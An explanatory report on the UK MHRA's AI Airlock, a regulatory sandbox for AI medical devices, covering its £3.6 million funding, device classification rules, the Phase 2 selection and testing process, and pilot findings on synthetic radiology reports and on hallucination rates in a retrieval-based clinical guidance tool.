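# The UK's AI Airlock: the £3.6 million expansion of a regulatory sandbox for AI medical devices

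## The £3.6 million award and the rules AI medical devices must meet

The AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices. In this supervised setting, the MHRA and developers test medical devices that use artificial intelligence (AI) against existing rules to find where the rules fail or are unclear. The programme began in spring 2024, and eleven developers have completed its first two rounds, a pilot in 2024–25 and Phase 2 in 2025–26. Their products range from software for drafting radiology reports to a tool for detecting genetic eye disease. Phase 3 opened on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* programme page.

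On 8 April 2026 the MHRA announced that its parent department, the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), had allocated the programme £3.6 million, or £1.2 million a year for three years, from 2026 to 2029. The agency said the award would let the programme plan beyond a single budget year and run longer, more ambitious tests. It gave no breakdown of the spending, set no targets and did not say how many products the money would cover.

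The promise of longer tests addresses a real complaint. In the pilot, the agency chose its developers in November 2024 and ended testing the following March (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report*, 2025). Phase 2 gave three developers about five months to test their products on data. The programme's technical experts thought six to twelve months more suitable (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026). A programme whose funding runs out every March, and which needs several months to recruit developers and agree test plans, has little chance of running a twelve-month test. The pilot team was aware of the problem, and one of its four objectives was to secure funding for future years.

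### Earlier funding and the size of the increase

Government funding for the Airlock dates from October 2023, when the MHRA announced that the DHSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would pay for its development. UKAuthority's *MHRA plans regulatory sandbox for AI in healthcare* placed that funding within a £118 million government programme on AI skills that also covered other projects. A year later, *Health Services*, a written answer to Parliament by the health minister Baroness Merron (2024), put the DHSC's spending on AI safety and regulation in health at £9.3 million. That sum supported both the Airlock and an advice service for developers and buyers of AI, run with three other public bodies. Neither figure isolates the cost of the pilot, so the £3.6 million award cannot be compared with it.

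In June 2025 the MHRA announced £1 million for Phase 2 in *AI breakthroughs drive expansion of ‘Airlock’ testing programme* (2025), and said that the Regulatory Innovation Office was backing it. The government had set up this office in October 2024 to help regulators make room for new technology. It is unclear how much of the £1 million came from the office. The Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) wrote that it had supported the launch of the Airlock's second year, but named no sum. The MHRA later wrote that the DHSC had funded Phase 2 and that both the DHSC and the office had backed it. For Phase 3 the MHRA named only the DHSC.

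The new money is £200,000 a year more than in Phase 2, a rise of 20 per cent, which is modest for something called an "expansion". The larger change is that the programme's funding is set for three years instead of one. The annual amount stays the same throughout, so if prices rose by 2.5 per cent a year, the £1.2 million paid in the third year would buy what about £1.14 million buys in the first.

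RQA's *MHRA expands AI Airlock programme* (2026), a notice on the website of a professional association for quality-assurance staff, misstated the £3.6 million award as £36 million. The award is also easy to confuse with the Regulatory Innovation Office's AI Capability Fund, an unconnected £3.6 million fund that pays for regulators to try out AI in their work.

### When software becomes a medical device

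The Airlock examines the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. These define a medical device as an instrument, software or other article that its maker intends for use on people for a medical purpose. Medical purposes include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring and treating disease, treating or compensating for an injury, and investigating or altering a process in the body. Products that work mainly by chemical action inside the body, as drugs do, fall under medicines law instead. Software can be a device without any hardware, and the same test applies whether or not it uses AI.

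Whether a product counts as a medical device therefore depends on its *intended purpose*, which the maker establishes in the label, instructions for use and advertising. A disclaimer in small print that the product "is not a medical device" does little to exempt it if the company promises earlier diagnosis on its website.

Whether the 2002 Regulations apply to a tool that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's note depends on whether it has a medical purpose. They would not normally apply if the maker sells it as dictation software, which turns speech into a word-for-word transcript. The maker might then add a large language model (LLM), an AI model that generates text, to condense fifteen minutes of conversation into half a page. The summary leaves out some of what the patient said, and the next doctor to open the record may rely on it. People in the field have disagreed about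 whether summarising in this way is a medical purpose. The Regulatory Innovation Office wrote in October 2025 that some of these tools, known as ambient scribes, come under the Regulations, and it listed their treatment among the issues that businesses and clinicians had raised. If the maker also adds a panel that names the patient's likely illness, the tool clearly has a medical purpose, because diagnosis is one by definition.

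Developers find this first step hard. About 40 organisations applied to the pilot, and the MHRA found that the difficulty they cited most often was working out whether their product counted as a medical device. Three of the four developers that finished the pilot had wanted to explore the question. The agency left it aside because it lacked time and staff and other regulatory partners were already looking at it, but returned to it in Phase 2.

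### Risk classes, self-certification and the UKCA mark

Once a product counts as a device, its intended purpose also decides its risk class. General medical devices fall into Class I (the lowest risk), Class IIa, Class IIb or Class III, depending on factors such as whether the device enters the body, how long it stays there and what harm a fault could do. Standalone software counts as an "active" device, the category for devices that run on a power source. It broadly belongs in Class IIa if the maker intends it for direct diagnosis, which in practice means it gives the diagnosis by itself or supplies the decisive information for one. It belongs in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs in a patient who could be in immediate danger when those signs change. Active devices are in Class I if no stricter rule applies.

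For the tool that writes consultation notes, the steps come out roughly as follows.

| What the maker intends the tool to do | Medical device? | Likely class in Great Britain | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce a word-for-word transcript | Normally not | None | Nobody, under device law |
| Summarise the consultation for use in the patient's care | Disputed, often yes | Class I | The maker |
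| Name the likely diagnosis | Yes | Class IIa or higher | An Approved Body |

The last row is open to dispute. A maker might argue that its software only lists possibilities for the doctor to weigh, none of them decisive, and therefore belongs in Class I. Northern Ireland applies the EU's newer device regulation, under which software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa or higher, so the same tool can be in a different class there than in Great Britain.

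A device's class determines who checks it. The maker of a Class I device does its own checking. It compiles a technical file with its risk analysis and its evidence that the product works, signs a declaration that the device meets the Regulations, and registers the device with the MHRA. If the device is sterile or has a measuring function, an outside body must check that aspect. The rules allow self-checking because Class I includes bandages, walking frames and reading glasses, and an independent review of each would cost a great deal and prevent little harm.

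For devices in Class IIa and above, the maker must hire an Approved Body, an organisation that the MHRA has designated to assess devices. The Approved Body audits the maker's quality system, which is its procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. It also examines technical files, more closely for higher classes. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, typically for up to five years, and audits the company again during that period. The MHRA does not approve devices before sale. It supervises the Approved Bodies, keeps the register and acts against products that turn out to be unsafe or to break the rules. A company that advertises its software as "MHRA registered" may only have certified the software itself and filled in the registration form.

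After either route, the maker can put the UKCA ("UK Conformity Assessed") mark on the product to declare that it meets the British rules. The mark alone doesn't show that anyone outside the company has looked at the evidence. If the device needed an Approved Body, that body's four-digit number appears next to the mark. Great Britain also accepts the EU's CE mark on many devices, so some products can be sold there legally without a UKCA mark.

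In vitro diagnostics, devices that examine samples taken from the body, have their own scheme, which covers software that reads images of tissue slides. Most makers in this scheme also certify their own products, but an Approved Body assesses tests on specified lists, such as HIV tests, and tests that people carry out on themselves.

These arrangements give a maker a reason to claim a narrower purpose for its product. A maker can self-certify a tool that summarises notes, but adding a diagnosis panel means months of outside review and additional fees. Choosing the narrower purpose is legitimate as long as the software keeps to it.

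### Rules for products that stay the same

That last condition is harder to apply to AI. The MHRA wrote in its Phase 2 report that concepts such as intended purpose, performance evaluation and change management developed around devices that are static and deterministic, meaning they stay as the maker built them and give the same output for the same input. A blood-pressure monitor is one example, so its maker can test a sample and apply the results to the thousands that follow from the same production line.

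Unlike the monitor, the notes tool uses an LLM, which can produce two different summaries from one recording. A single run through a set of test consultations therefore shows only one of many possible sets of notes. The maker has to think in terms of error rates, and rare errors are easy to miss. If the tool invents a symptom in one note out of every thousand, a test on 200 notes has about an 82 per cent chance of containing no such error, yet a large hospital could encounter the error within days. The tool may also perform well on recordings from a quiet consulting room but worse in an emergency department, or with accents that were scarce in the test recordings.

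The maker of a notes tool often rents its LLM from another company, which may replace the model several times a year. After each replacement, the summaries can become shorter or fuller, or start to mention likely diagnoses, even though the maker hasn't changed its own code. Large changes to a device require a fresh assessment, but the MHRA accepts that makers lack clear thresholds for which updates count. Companies would put off improvements, including safety fixes, if every update needed a new review, but without any reviews the certificate would describe a product that no longer existed within a year or two. No outsider reviews even the original version of a Class I tool, so the maker alone judges whether its product has changed too much.

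The law still covers AI devices. Makers in every class must manage risks and monitor their devices once they are in use, and the MHRA regards the existing framework as a well-established foundation. The notes tool also writes into the medical record, and the MHRA pointed out in its pilot report that health and social care law sets a separate duty on the accuracy of health records. Developers lack a settled reading of how these duties apply to software that varies and changes, and the Airlock exists to work one out using real products. Meanwhile, the Regulations are being reformed.

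### The sandbox and the bodies that run it

Other British regulators had sandboxes before the MHRA did. The Financial Conduct Authority works with firms that want to try products on real consumers under controlled conditions, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, runs a sandbox for products that use personal data in new ways. The MHRA's pilot report classes the Airlock as a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies look for gaps in the rules, rather than an operational sandbox, which may offer developers data, a place to test or another route to market. The case for the method is that developers tend to know little about regulation and regulators little about new products, and both learn by working on the same test plan. The agency also cited research that found sandboxes take a lot of staff time and are difficult to scale up.

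The MHRA's *AI Airlock background* page says that taking part should help a developer towards conformity with the rules, but that the programme does not aim to guarantee it. Ministers have sometimes implied that the Airlock does more. Merron told Parliament that developers would validate tools there in real clinical settings, "ensuring they meet National Health Service standards". A developer that leaves the Airlock still has to classify its product, compile its file and, where the class requires it, pay an Approved Body. The programme's budget also doesn't cover all the costs of testing. Applicants to the pilot paid no fee, but they had to fund their own studies and obtain their own data, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* page.

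The MHRA leads the programme with three partners: the DHSC, which funds it; the NHS AI Team, which has the role the NHS AI Lab had in the pilot; and Team AB, a consortium of the UK's Approved Bodies. Most of these products would be used in the NHS, which can show how hospitals buy, install and monitor them. Team AB's members apply the Regulations to particular products every week. If two Approved Bodies interpret a rule differently, two makers with similar software get different answers. The MHRA said it brought in Team AB partly to make interpretation more consistent.

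The Governance Board, led by clinicians, oversees the programme and decides which developers take part. Its members come from the DHSC, the MHRA, universities and industry. The Airlock Committee of Experts advises on individual projects. It includes Approved Bodies, NHS staff, AI specialists, the ICO and three public bodies whose decisions also affect whether a product reaches patients: the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use; the Care Quality Commission, which inspects care providers in England; and the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research. Warren (2026) explained in *Why we’re engaging with the AI Airlock* that the Health Research Authority is interested because it wants innovation to be safe and ethical, with patients at the centre.

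Involving so many organisations creates a risk of conflicting interests. An Approved Body that helps a developer think through its evidence in the Airlock may later charge that developer to assess the same product, and industry figures on the Board may learn about a competitor's plans. In the pilot, the MHRA required everyone on the two groups to sign confidentiality agreements and declare their interests. One participant told the pilot's evaluators that the committee and the Airlock team had protected the advisers' independence by acting as a firewall between them and the companies.

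## How a product enters the AI Airlock and is tested

Phase 2, the fullest example of the procedure, took almost a year. The MHRA called for applications at a webinar on 19 June 2025, and the last candidates finished their analysis in May 2026.

| When | Step | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June to 14 July 2025 | Applications | Developers |
| July to September 2025 | Sifting, interviews and selection | The Airlock team, with the Governance Board approving the choice |
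| October 2025 | Onboarding, and public announcement of seven candidates on 16 October | The Airlock team and the candidates |
| October 2025 to January 2026 | Situation assessment and test plan | The Airlock team and the candidates |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Testing on data, then analysis | Three of the candidates |
| February 2026 | Three workshops | The candidates and outside experts |
| June and July 2026 | Publication of the programme report and the case studies | The MHRA and the candidates |

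### Applying

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2* application form had 40 questions. Applicants described the product and its intended purpose, stated its stage of development, and said whether they had a quality management system. They also chose the regulatory problems they wanted to explore from a list of 22, which ranged from cyber security to taking a device out of service.

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 application* page required an applicant to be a legal entity with the right to market its product in the UK, and to commit to the whole programme. The product had to offer a benefit to patients, be innovative, present a regulatory challenge and be ready for a trial. The requirement for a regulatory challenge is unusual because it makes a product with a clear legal position a poor candidate, since the regulator would learn little from it.

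Applicants were ready for a trial if they had a clear problem to test, staff to work on it, a quality system and access to data. They stated on the form whether they had immediate access to all the data they needed. If not, they had 250 characters to explain how and when they would get it.

A product did not have to be a medical device yet, because the form accepted products "aiming to be" one. Numan, a digital healthcare company, entered a weight-management chatbot that it believed was not currently a device. It wanted to know which future features would make the chatbot one.

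The MHRA received 51 applications for Phase 2. Micro and small firms, those with up to 50 employees, submitted 76 per cent of them, close to their 77 per cent share in the pilot. Large companies and universities submitted 8 per cent each. The MHRA had suggested that the pilot's two-week application window was too short for large companies and universities, which need longer to approve an application internally. Phase 2 allowed three weeks, but the number of large companies rose only from two to about four. One extra week is a weak test of that explanation. Another possible reason is that small firms have more to gain from free access to a regulator.

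The pilot's total is slightly uncertain because *MHRA* (2026), an outside case study of the programme by the Datasphere Initiative, puts it at 36 instead of about 40.

Most of the Phase 2 products were at an early stage. The MHRA classed 68 per cent as operational prototypes or in pre-clinical work, 14 per cent as already on the market, and the rest as at the concept or design stage. It did not break down the pilot's applicants by stage. The Phase 2 applicants selected a wide range of problems. The most common, the interaction between people and AI, accounted for only 13 per cent of selections, followed by clinical or performance evaluation at 12 per cent.

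### Choosing seven products for three problems

In the pilot, two members of the Airlock team separately reviewed each application against the criteria. When they disagreed, the team decided in a group discussion. This left nine applicants, and interviews reduced them to five. The MHRA followed a similar process in Phase 2. The team drew up a longlist, interviewed applicants and proposed a final group, which the Governance Board approved in September.

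The team took what it called a portfolio approach, choosing products it could learn the most from as a group. A strong application could be rejected because another product raised the same question more clearly. In the pilot, each candidate explored a separate problem, and some participants thought the team would learn more in later rounds if several candidates worked on related problems. In Phase 2, the team assigned at least two products to each of three problems. If a chatbot and a note-writing tool are both hard to keep within their intended purpose, the difficulty is less likely to be specific to one company's software.

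The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort* page lists the seven.

| Problem | Tested on data and in a workshop | Workshop only |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a product within its intended purpose | TORTUS, which writes clinical notes from consultations | Nu and Aegis, Numan's chatbot and the software that checks its messages |
| Measuring the performance of AI in vitro diagnostics | PANProfiler Colorectal, Panakeia's software for finding tumour markers in images of tissue slides | Octopath, which also analyses tissue slides |
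| Monitoring and updating a device after release | Safe Summarisation, NHS England's tool for summarising hospital stays | Eye2Gene, which helps diagnose genetic eye disease, and DeepX AI, which triages skin lesions |

The call for applications had offered places to "up to 4 candidates". The MHRA admitted seven, but four of them joined only the workshops, leaving three to test on data. The MHRA said the four workshop candidates would bring different product types, clinical areas and stages of development to each problem. Workshops also suit products that exist only as concepts or have no data to test, and they require far less work from both sides than months of experiments.

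Two of those three, TORTUS and PANProfiler Colorectal, were already in use in the UK, while only 14 per cent of applicants had a product on the market. A company with a working product and a supply of data can start testing sooner, which matters in a programme lasting a few months. But most of Phase 2's experimental evidence therefore comes from products that are more mature than the typical applicant's.

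NHS England was in an awkward position because it was represented on the Governance Board, which approved the cohort, and one of the seven products was its own.

### From a regulatory problem to a test plan

Each candidate began with a *situation assessment*, in which the Airlock team and the developer went through how the product works, what it is for and where the rules seem unclear. An applicant's first question is often too broad to test. Panakeia, for example, asked how regulation of AI diagnostics could standardise performance, updates, datasets and explanations while still allowing innovation. The company split this question into four investigations, one for each of those subjects.

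The Airlock team also led a *regulatory gap analysis*, a search through legislation, standards and guidance for passages that are ambiguous, incomplete, outdated or a poor fit for AI. In the pilot, the team asked experts which documents mattered, then read the five to ten most relevant to each problem in depth. The MHRA acknowledged that it may have missed relevant material by reading only a selection. The team counted any room for improvement as a gap, from loose wording in a guidance note to a loophole in the law, so its list of gaps mixes serious failures of the law with drafting problems.

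The developer and the team then wrote the test plan together, covering the hypotheses, methods, timetable and likely risks. Much of this work involved narrowing the plan. TORTUS wanted to know whether two safety mechanisms kept its notes within the product's intended purpose, and it first planned to vary the clinical setting, the length of the consultation, the note template and several other factors. Because users can customise the templates, there were hundreds of them, and testing each would have needed a huge sample. The final plan for real consultations compared the eight combinations of three yes-or-no variables: whether each of the two mechanisms was switched on, and whether the clinician had typed in extra context.

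Planning took most of November and December, and some of it ran into January. Several pilot candidates had also found that writing the plan took longer than expected.

### The three test environments

The Airlock has three settings for tests, and a test plan can use one or several of them.

A **simulation** is a workshop where experts discuss how the rules would apply to a realistic case, without needing to run any software. The organisers can change the case to see whether the answers change. For instance, Numan presented its chatbot in stages, starting with general lifestyle advice and then adding blood test results and a memory of past conversations. Participants considered at which stage it became a medical device.

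The MHRA and the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, held three in-person workshops in February 2026, one for each problem. Each began with a joint session and then split into separate rooms for each product. Participants included clinicians, patient representatives, Approved Bodies, other regulators and the developers. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* covers the workshop on TORTUS and Numan, which also tested ideas for controlling drift and off-label use.

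A workshop can show where informed people disagree about a rule, but not how often a product makes mistakes. The result also depends on who attends, and TORTUS thought that some participants' limited knowledge of LLMs had constrained the discussion. It had hoped to draw up a checklist there for spotting notes that went beyond the product's purpose, but had to finish it afterwards. After the pilot, the MHRA described its workshop findings as exploratory because it had no structured method for analysing them.

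**Virtual** testing means running the software on a controlled set of data outside the clinic. The data can be old patient records with the identifying details removed, or synthetic records. TORTUS used about 490 simulated consultations, mostly from public research collections. It could plant misleading instructions in them to see how the software responded, which would be unacceptable in a real patient's notes. But simulated consultations have less background noise than real ones, and fewer people talking over one another.

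In the Airlock, **real-world** testing takes place in the setting where clinicians would use the product, but separately from patient care, so the software's output does not affect treatment decisions. The MHRA specified in its Phase 2 report that these tests use retrospective or synthetic data. Robin (2025), a member of the Airlock team, explained in the post *Building on the Spirit of Exploration* that the process and types of data resemble those of virtual testing, and that the difference is the clinical setting.

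Testing in the Airlock is also not a clinical investigation, which studies how a device performs in patients and requires the maker to notify the MHRA. A successful real-world test in the Airlock therefore does not show that patients were safe or did better when doctors relied on the product.

TORTUS's test is an example of such a trial. The company built a system that ran in "shadow" mode. While clinicians used the product as normal, the system passed their consultations through other versions of the software and recorded the scores but not the consultations themselves. Because the speech and the users were real, the test provides stronger evidence than the simulated consultations. It also loosely fits the MHRA's definition, since the company keeps no archive of consultations and had to process new ones. However, clinicians never saw the shadow notes, so the test could not show whether they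 would have caught the errors.

The official accounts disagree about how much real-world testing took place. The MHRA wrote in its programme report that all three candidates that tested on data did both virtual and real-world tests. In its chapter of the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), Panakeia wrote that it did no testing in a real clinical or operational environment. Its data came from 791 real patients at a hospital in Leeds, but it ran the software on its own secure system. If Panakeia is right, at most two of the eleven products in the programme's first two rounds had a real-world test in Phase 2.

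### Who runs the tests and who pays for them

The Airlock team and the developer form a project group, which reports to the Governance Board. The Board deals with risks and difficult questions that the groups refer to it. In the pilot, each candidate had its own case manager at the MHRA, and the groups met at least once a week during the winter. The MHRA renamed the pilot's Supervisory Committee the Airlock Committee of Experts to describe its advisory role more accurately.

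The candidates carried out all the virtual and real-world tests in Phase 2 and analysed the results themselves, though the MHRA helped to shape the hypotheses and advised on methods. Each candidate then wrote a case study. The MHRA drew on these case studies, the workshops and the gap analysis for its programme report, looking for findings that recurred across products.

The experimental results are therefore companies' findings about their own products. TORTUS tested its own safety mechanisms, using a measure of drift it had also designed. In the pilot, the MHRA did not review the candidates' technical files or see their datasets, so it could not check whether the data would have counted as proper clinical evidence under the Regulations. It considered this appropriate because it was looking for problems in the rules, not judging whether products complied with them. That is a fair defence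 for a finding such as "the guidance does not define this term", which does not depend on the data, but a weaker one for an error rate, which another party would need to reproduce before anyone relied on it.

Candidates also bear most of the cost, as they did in the pilot. The advice is free, including data protection help from the Information Commissioner's Office for those who ask. But each candidate pays for its studies and data, provides the place to test, and supplies staff for meetings, workshops and the final report. One pilot candidate told the evaluators that the work was difficult and time-consuming, but that the company would have had to do it anyway. This is more likely to be true of a firm preparing a product for sale than of one still deciding whether to build it.

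Pilot candidates signed terms of engagement that were not legally binding. Phase 2 candidates agreed to terms on confidentiality and commitment. Applicants could withdraw their consent at any time during the application process, and the MHRA reserved the right to remove candidates that no longer met the requirements.

### What a candidate gets in return

The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) states that the Airlock "is not a route to market". It offers no faster assessment and does not suspend the Regulations for a candidate. TORTUS was a self-certified Class I device when it entered, and its maker remained responsible for that classification throughout. The MHRA states that the published case studies are neither guidance nor policy, so they do not settle questions of classification either.

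Candidates get detailed discussions with the regulator and the people who assess devices, who also help to write the test plan. Pilot candidates said they had come to understand the gaps in the rules better, improved their own safety testing, and gained a higher public profile and greater legitimacy. The MHRA expects developers to use their Airlock reports when they seek funding or assessment. For a hospital or investor, such a report is evidence that the company has examined a regulatory problem with expert help, but not that the MHRA has found the product safe.

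### Withdrawals and delays

One of the pilot's five candidates, Lenus Health, withdrew after going into administration, a form of insolvency. Its software was designed to predict risk in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. The remaining four were three LLM products and a service for monitoring other companies' AI, so the pilot ended without a product that predicts the course of a disease.

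This problem will recur because three quarters of the programme's applicants are small firms. Phase 2 applicants had to confirm on the form that they had the capacity and resources to take part for the whole project, but they did not have to provide accounts or proof of funding. The MHRA also said it might keep a list of reserve candidates. A reserve would help only if a withdrawal came early, because the new candidate would need two or three months to prepare a test plan. All seven Phase 2 candidates completed the round.

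Time was a more general difficulty. The MHRA had planned to finish Phase 2 by the end of March 2026, less than six months after it announced the candidates. Testing on data did not begin until December or January and lasted about five months, plus roughly another month for analysis. The three candidates were still testing when the February workshops took place, so experts could comment on early results and suggest changes but could not examine the final figures.

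This overrun probably explains why official sources give two dates for the end of Phase 2. The MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026) and the main text of the programme report date the phase from April 2025 to March 2026, which matches the government's financial year. The MHRA gives May 2026 on its current programme page, and the timetable at the back of the programme report shows candidates finishing their tests and analysis in April and May. It appears that the funded year ended in March but the work continued until May.

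The later date is the useful one for a developer working out how much staff time to set aside. The call for applications told candidates to expect to complete testing within six months. Participants testing on data were involved from early October until April or May, and also had to write a case study.

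## What the pilot tested: synthetic data, LLM errors, explanations and live monitoring

The MHRA published the results from the pilot's four remaining candidates on 16 October 2025. The tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the error rates are a poor guide to current products, but such software is still difficult to test. The MHRA described the results as a snapshot of longer validation work by the companies.

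### Philips AutoImpression: synthetic radiology reports

A radiologist's report on a scan contains detailed findings and a short "impression" that summarises what the referring doctor needs to know. AutoImpression, a Philips feature then in early development, uses an LLM to draft the impression from the findings. To test it, the company needed a large and varied set of reports, including reports on abnormalities and patient groups that are scarce in existing collections. It proposed using an LLM to write them. Such *synthetic data* imitate patient records without describing real patients. The Medical Devices Regulations do not state whether manufacturers may use them as evidence, and the MHRA found no guidance on how good synthetic text has to be.

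Philips started from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from more than 280,000 critical-care patients at a Boston hospital. It generated 4,000 synthetic reports by giving an LLM real reports and telling it to write others with the same structure, type of scan and reason for the scan, but different findings. An LLM then wrote impressions for both real and synthetic reports, and another LLM, the "judge", scored each impression from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, clarity and groundedness (whether the findings support the impression).

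A useful synthetic report should read like a real one but describe a different case, so Philips measured style and clinical content separately. For content, it extracted diagnosis codes from the real and synthetic reports and found several codes that appeared only in the synthetic ones. It also used BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, to compare each real report with its synthetic counterpart. Most pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means almost identical in meaning. Philips interpreted these scores as a sign of the variety it had asked for. For style, it compared phrasing, grammar and readability. One of the two radiologists who reviewed a sample could not tell the synthetic reports from the real ones.

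Automatic scores like these are only useful if they match what a radiologist would think, and the evidence that they do is weak. Two radiologists, both from Philips's clinical team, compared 20 pairs of reports. Their scores did not correlate with each other, except for a negative correlation (−0.52) on how professional the language of the real reports was. Philips then compared the average of their scores with its automatic measures. Two of the seven correlations were statistically significant, one of them only just. That one, between a measure of shared phrasing and understandability, was 0.44, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.74. Because the two radiologists disagreed so much, their average score is a poor standard for calibrating the automatic measures. The MHRA suggested that the sample was too small or that the radiologists had too little guidance on scoring.

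The LLM judge did better, but not well enough to work alone. Two radiologists reviewed its scores for 70 reports and their impressions. They agreed with 84 per cent of its scores for clarity, 78 per cent for groundedness, 75 per cent for accuracy and 65 per cent for completeness. The judge tended to give high marks, often a 9. It also favoured impressions that included recommendations, even inappropriate ones such as advice to operate, which radiologists do not normally give. When an impression left something out, the judge often marked it down for groundedness, while the radiologists counted this under completeness. The MHRA was also concerned about "circularity", the risk that one LLM will repeat another's errors and biases instead of catching them.

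The MHRA published no figures for the most important safety test, which was how many planted errors the judge caught. Philips made 100 altered reports from 20 real ones and another 100 from 20 synthetic ones, adding errors such as swapping left and right, naming the wrong organ or reversing a negative finding. A judge that misses a change from "no fracture" to "fracture" is not useful as a safety check, however well it assesses clarity. The published results also do not compare the quality of impressions written from real and synthetic reports, although the first hypothesis was that quality would not differ. Philips did not have time to assess whether AutoImpression's own summaries were clinically accurate.

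Another problem was that, according to the MHRA, MIMIC-IV had also been part of the training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the LLM in the study. Developers normally keep training and test data apart, because a model can do well on data it was trained on but poorly on new data.

The MHRA concluded that LLMs can generate varied and clinically relevant reports if people and automated methods both check them thoroughly. The test supports the claim about variety but did not show which checks are good enough. The agency recommended guidance on acceptable uses and minimum quality, but did not say when synthetic data may replace patient data. It also wants clearer rules on when synthetic records fall outside data protection law, which depends on whether anyone could trace them back to a patient.

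Until there is such guidance, synthetic reports are easiest to defend as extra test cases, for example to check how software handles a rare tumour. They are a poor way to estimate the software's error rate in a particular hospital. Philips deliberately gave its synthetic reports a different mix of diseases from the real ones, and software that does well on one mix may do badly on another.

### AutoMedica SmartGuideline: answers from a verified source

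SmartGuideline uses national guidance to answer clinicians' questions on topics such as diagnosis, drug doses and referrals. Its developer, AutoMedica, wanted to know how a maker could control two risks of LLMs. One is hallucination, where the model produces text that its source material does not support. The other is *non-determinism*, where it gives different answers to the same question. Before the results were in, the MHRA's *Exploring AI in Healthcare* (2025) gave the project another aim, to determine how much clinical evidence of safety is enough.

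An ordinary LLM answers from patterns it learned in training, so it can produce a plausible dose that appears in no guideline. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) adds a search of trusted documents before the model writes anything. A typical system works as follows:

1. The developer divides the documents into passages and indexes them by meaning.
2. When a clinician asks a question, the software searches the index for the most relevant passages.
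3. The software gives the LLM these passages along with the question, and instructs it to answer from them.
4. The LLM writes an answer with references to the passages, so that the clinician can check it.
5. If the search finds nothing relevant, the software says so instead of answering.

AutoMedica's version searches a database that links related items. The database contains guidelines, summaries and patient leaflets from NICE, and some of the drug information in the British National Formulary (BNF), the standard UK reference for prescribers.

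RAG can fail when the search misses the right passage because the question uses different words. SmartGuideline, for example, answered a question about the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". The LLM may also add something that the retrieved passages do not contain.

AutoMedica compared SmartGuideline with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, used without RAG. Doctors received random questions from NICE guidance or the BNF and put them to one of the two systems without knowing which. Reviewers then checked every answer by hand.

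| Version tested | System | Answers checked | Hallucinations | No answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | SmartGuideline | 333 or 413 | 0 | 35 |
| Early prototype | GPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%), all major | 0 |
| Later version | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Later version | GPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The first sample size is uncertain. The programme report gives 413, but the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, an account of a workshop on hallucinations held on 28 February 2025, gives 333. The programme report probably used the total for both systems by mistake, since 333 plus the second system's 80 is 413. If so, the prototype failed to answer 10.5 per cent of questions, not 8.5 per cent.

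The difference in hallucinations is large and statistically significant. However, with no errors in 436 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 0.7 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The MHRA recognised that hallucinations may be too rare to show up before a product goes on sale, and recommended that guidance emphasise monitoring and reporting afterwards.

The hallucination figure for GPT-4o also needs care, because only 7 of the 23 hallucinations involved factual errors, equal to 1.6 per cent of its answers. Twelve involved correct information that had no support in the source material, and 8 involved incorrect guideline sources. Some answers fell into more than one group. The questions also came from the sources that SmartGuideline searches, while GPT-4o had to rely on its training.

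The comparison shows that SmartGuideline was more reliable than a general chatbot on questions about national guidance. It cannot show how much of the improvement came from RAG, because SmartGuideline also had strict safety rules. OncoFlow, another pilot product, also used RAG and still had a hallucination rate of 3.4 per cent.

AutoMedica's prototype left some questions unanswered because of its safety rules. The company reduced the number of unanswered questions after it added drug information and made other changes, and in the later test SmartGuideline did not differ significantly from GPT-4o. AutoMedica considered a missing answer to carry no clinical risk, since it gives the doctor nothing to act on. But participants in the MHRA workshop argued that missing information can be as harmful as false information, especially if the clinician does not know it is missing.

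This disagreement is partly about definitions. AutoMedica counted an omission only when the system gave no answer at all. An answer that gave the right dose but left out a warning for patients with kidney disease would not count, even though it is more dangerous than no answer. A figure for overall accuracy might have covered such cases. AutoMedica had named the rate of accurate answers as its main measure of effectiveness, but the published results do not include it.

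The company also converted its results into risk scores by multiplying likelihood by severity, which gave GPT-4o a 9 and SmartGuideline a 2. It gave SmartGuideline's hallucinations the lowest severity because none had occurred. But a wrong dose would do the same harm whichever system produced it, so the absence of errors should have lowered only the likelihood score.

To measure variation, AutoMedica put 1,000 questions to SmartGuideline ten times each. The repeated answers varied more in wording than in content, scoring 94 and 97 per cent on two measures of similarity in meaning, but 0.58 and 0.69 on two measures of shared wording, where 1 means identical. Because the wording changed between repeats, the outputs were not deterministic, although the MHRA called them "consistent, deterministic". High scores for similarity in meaning can also hide dangerous differences, since two long answers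 may match except that one recommends 5 mg of a drug and the other 50 mg.

AutoMedica postponed the same test on GPT-4o because of the cost. The pilot therefore provides no evidence that RAG made answers more consistent. The prototype was set to always choose the most likely next word, which reduces variation with or without RAG.

Nineteen trainee GPs also tried the product. All of them thought the answers they assessed were at least moderately supported by scientific and clinical consensus, but 28 per cent saw a potential for bias. In discussion, they attributed this mainly to the guidelines, which they felt did not always represent diverse populations. RAG cannot correct a gap in the documents it searches. More experienced doctors might use the tool differently.

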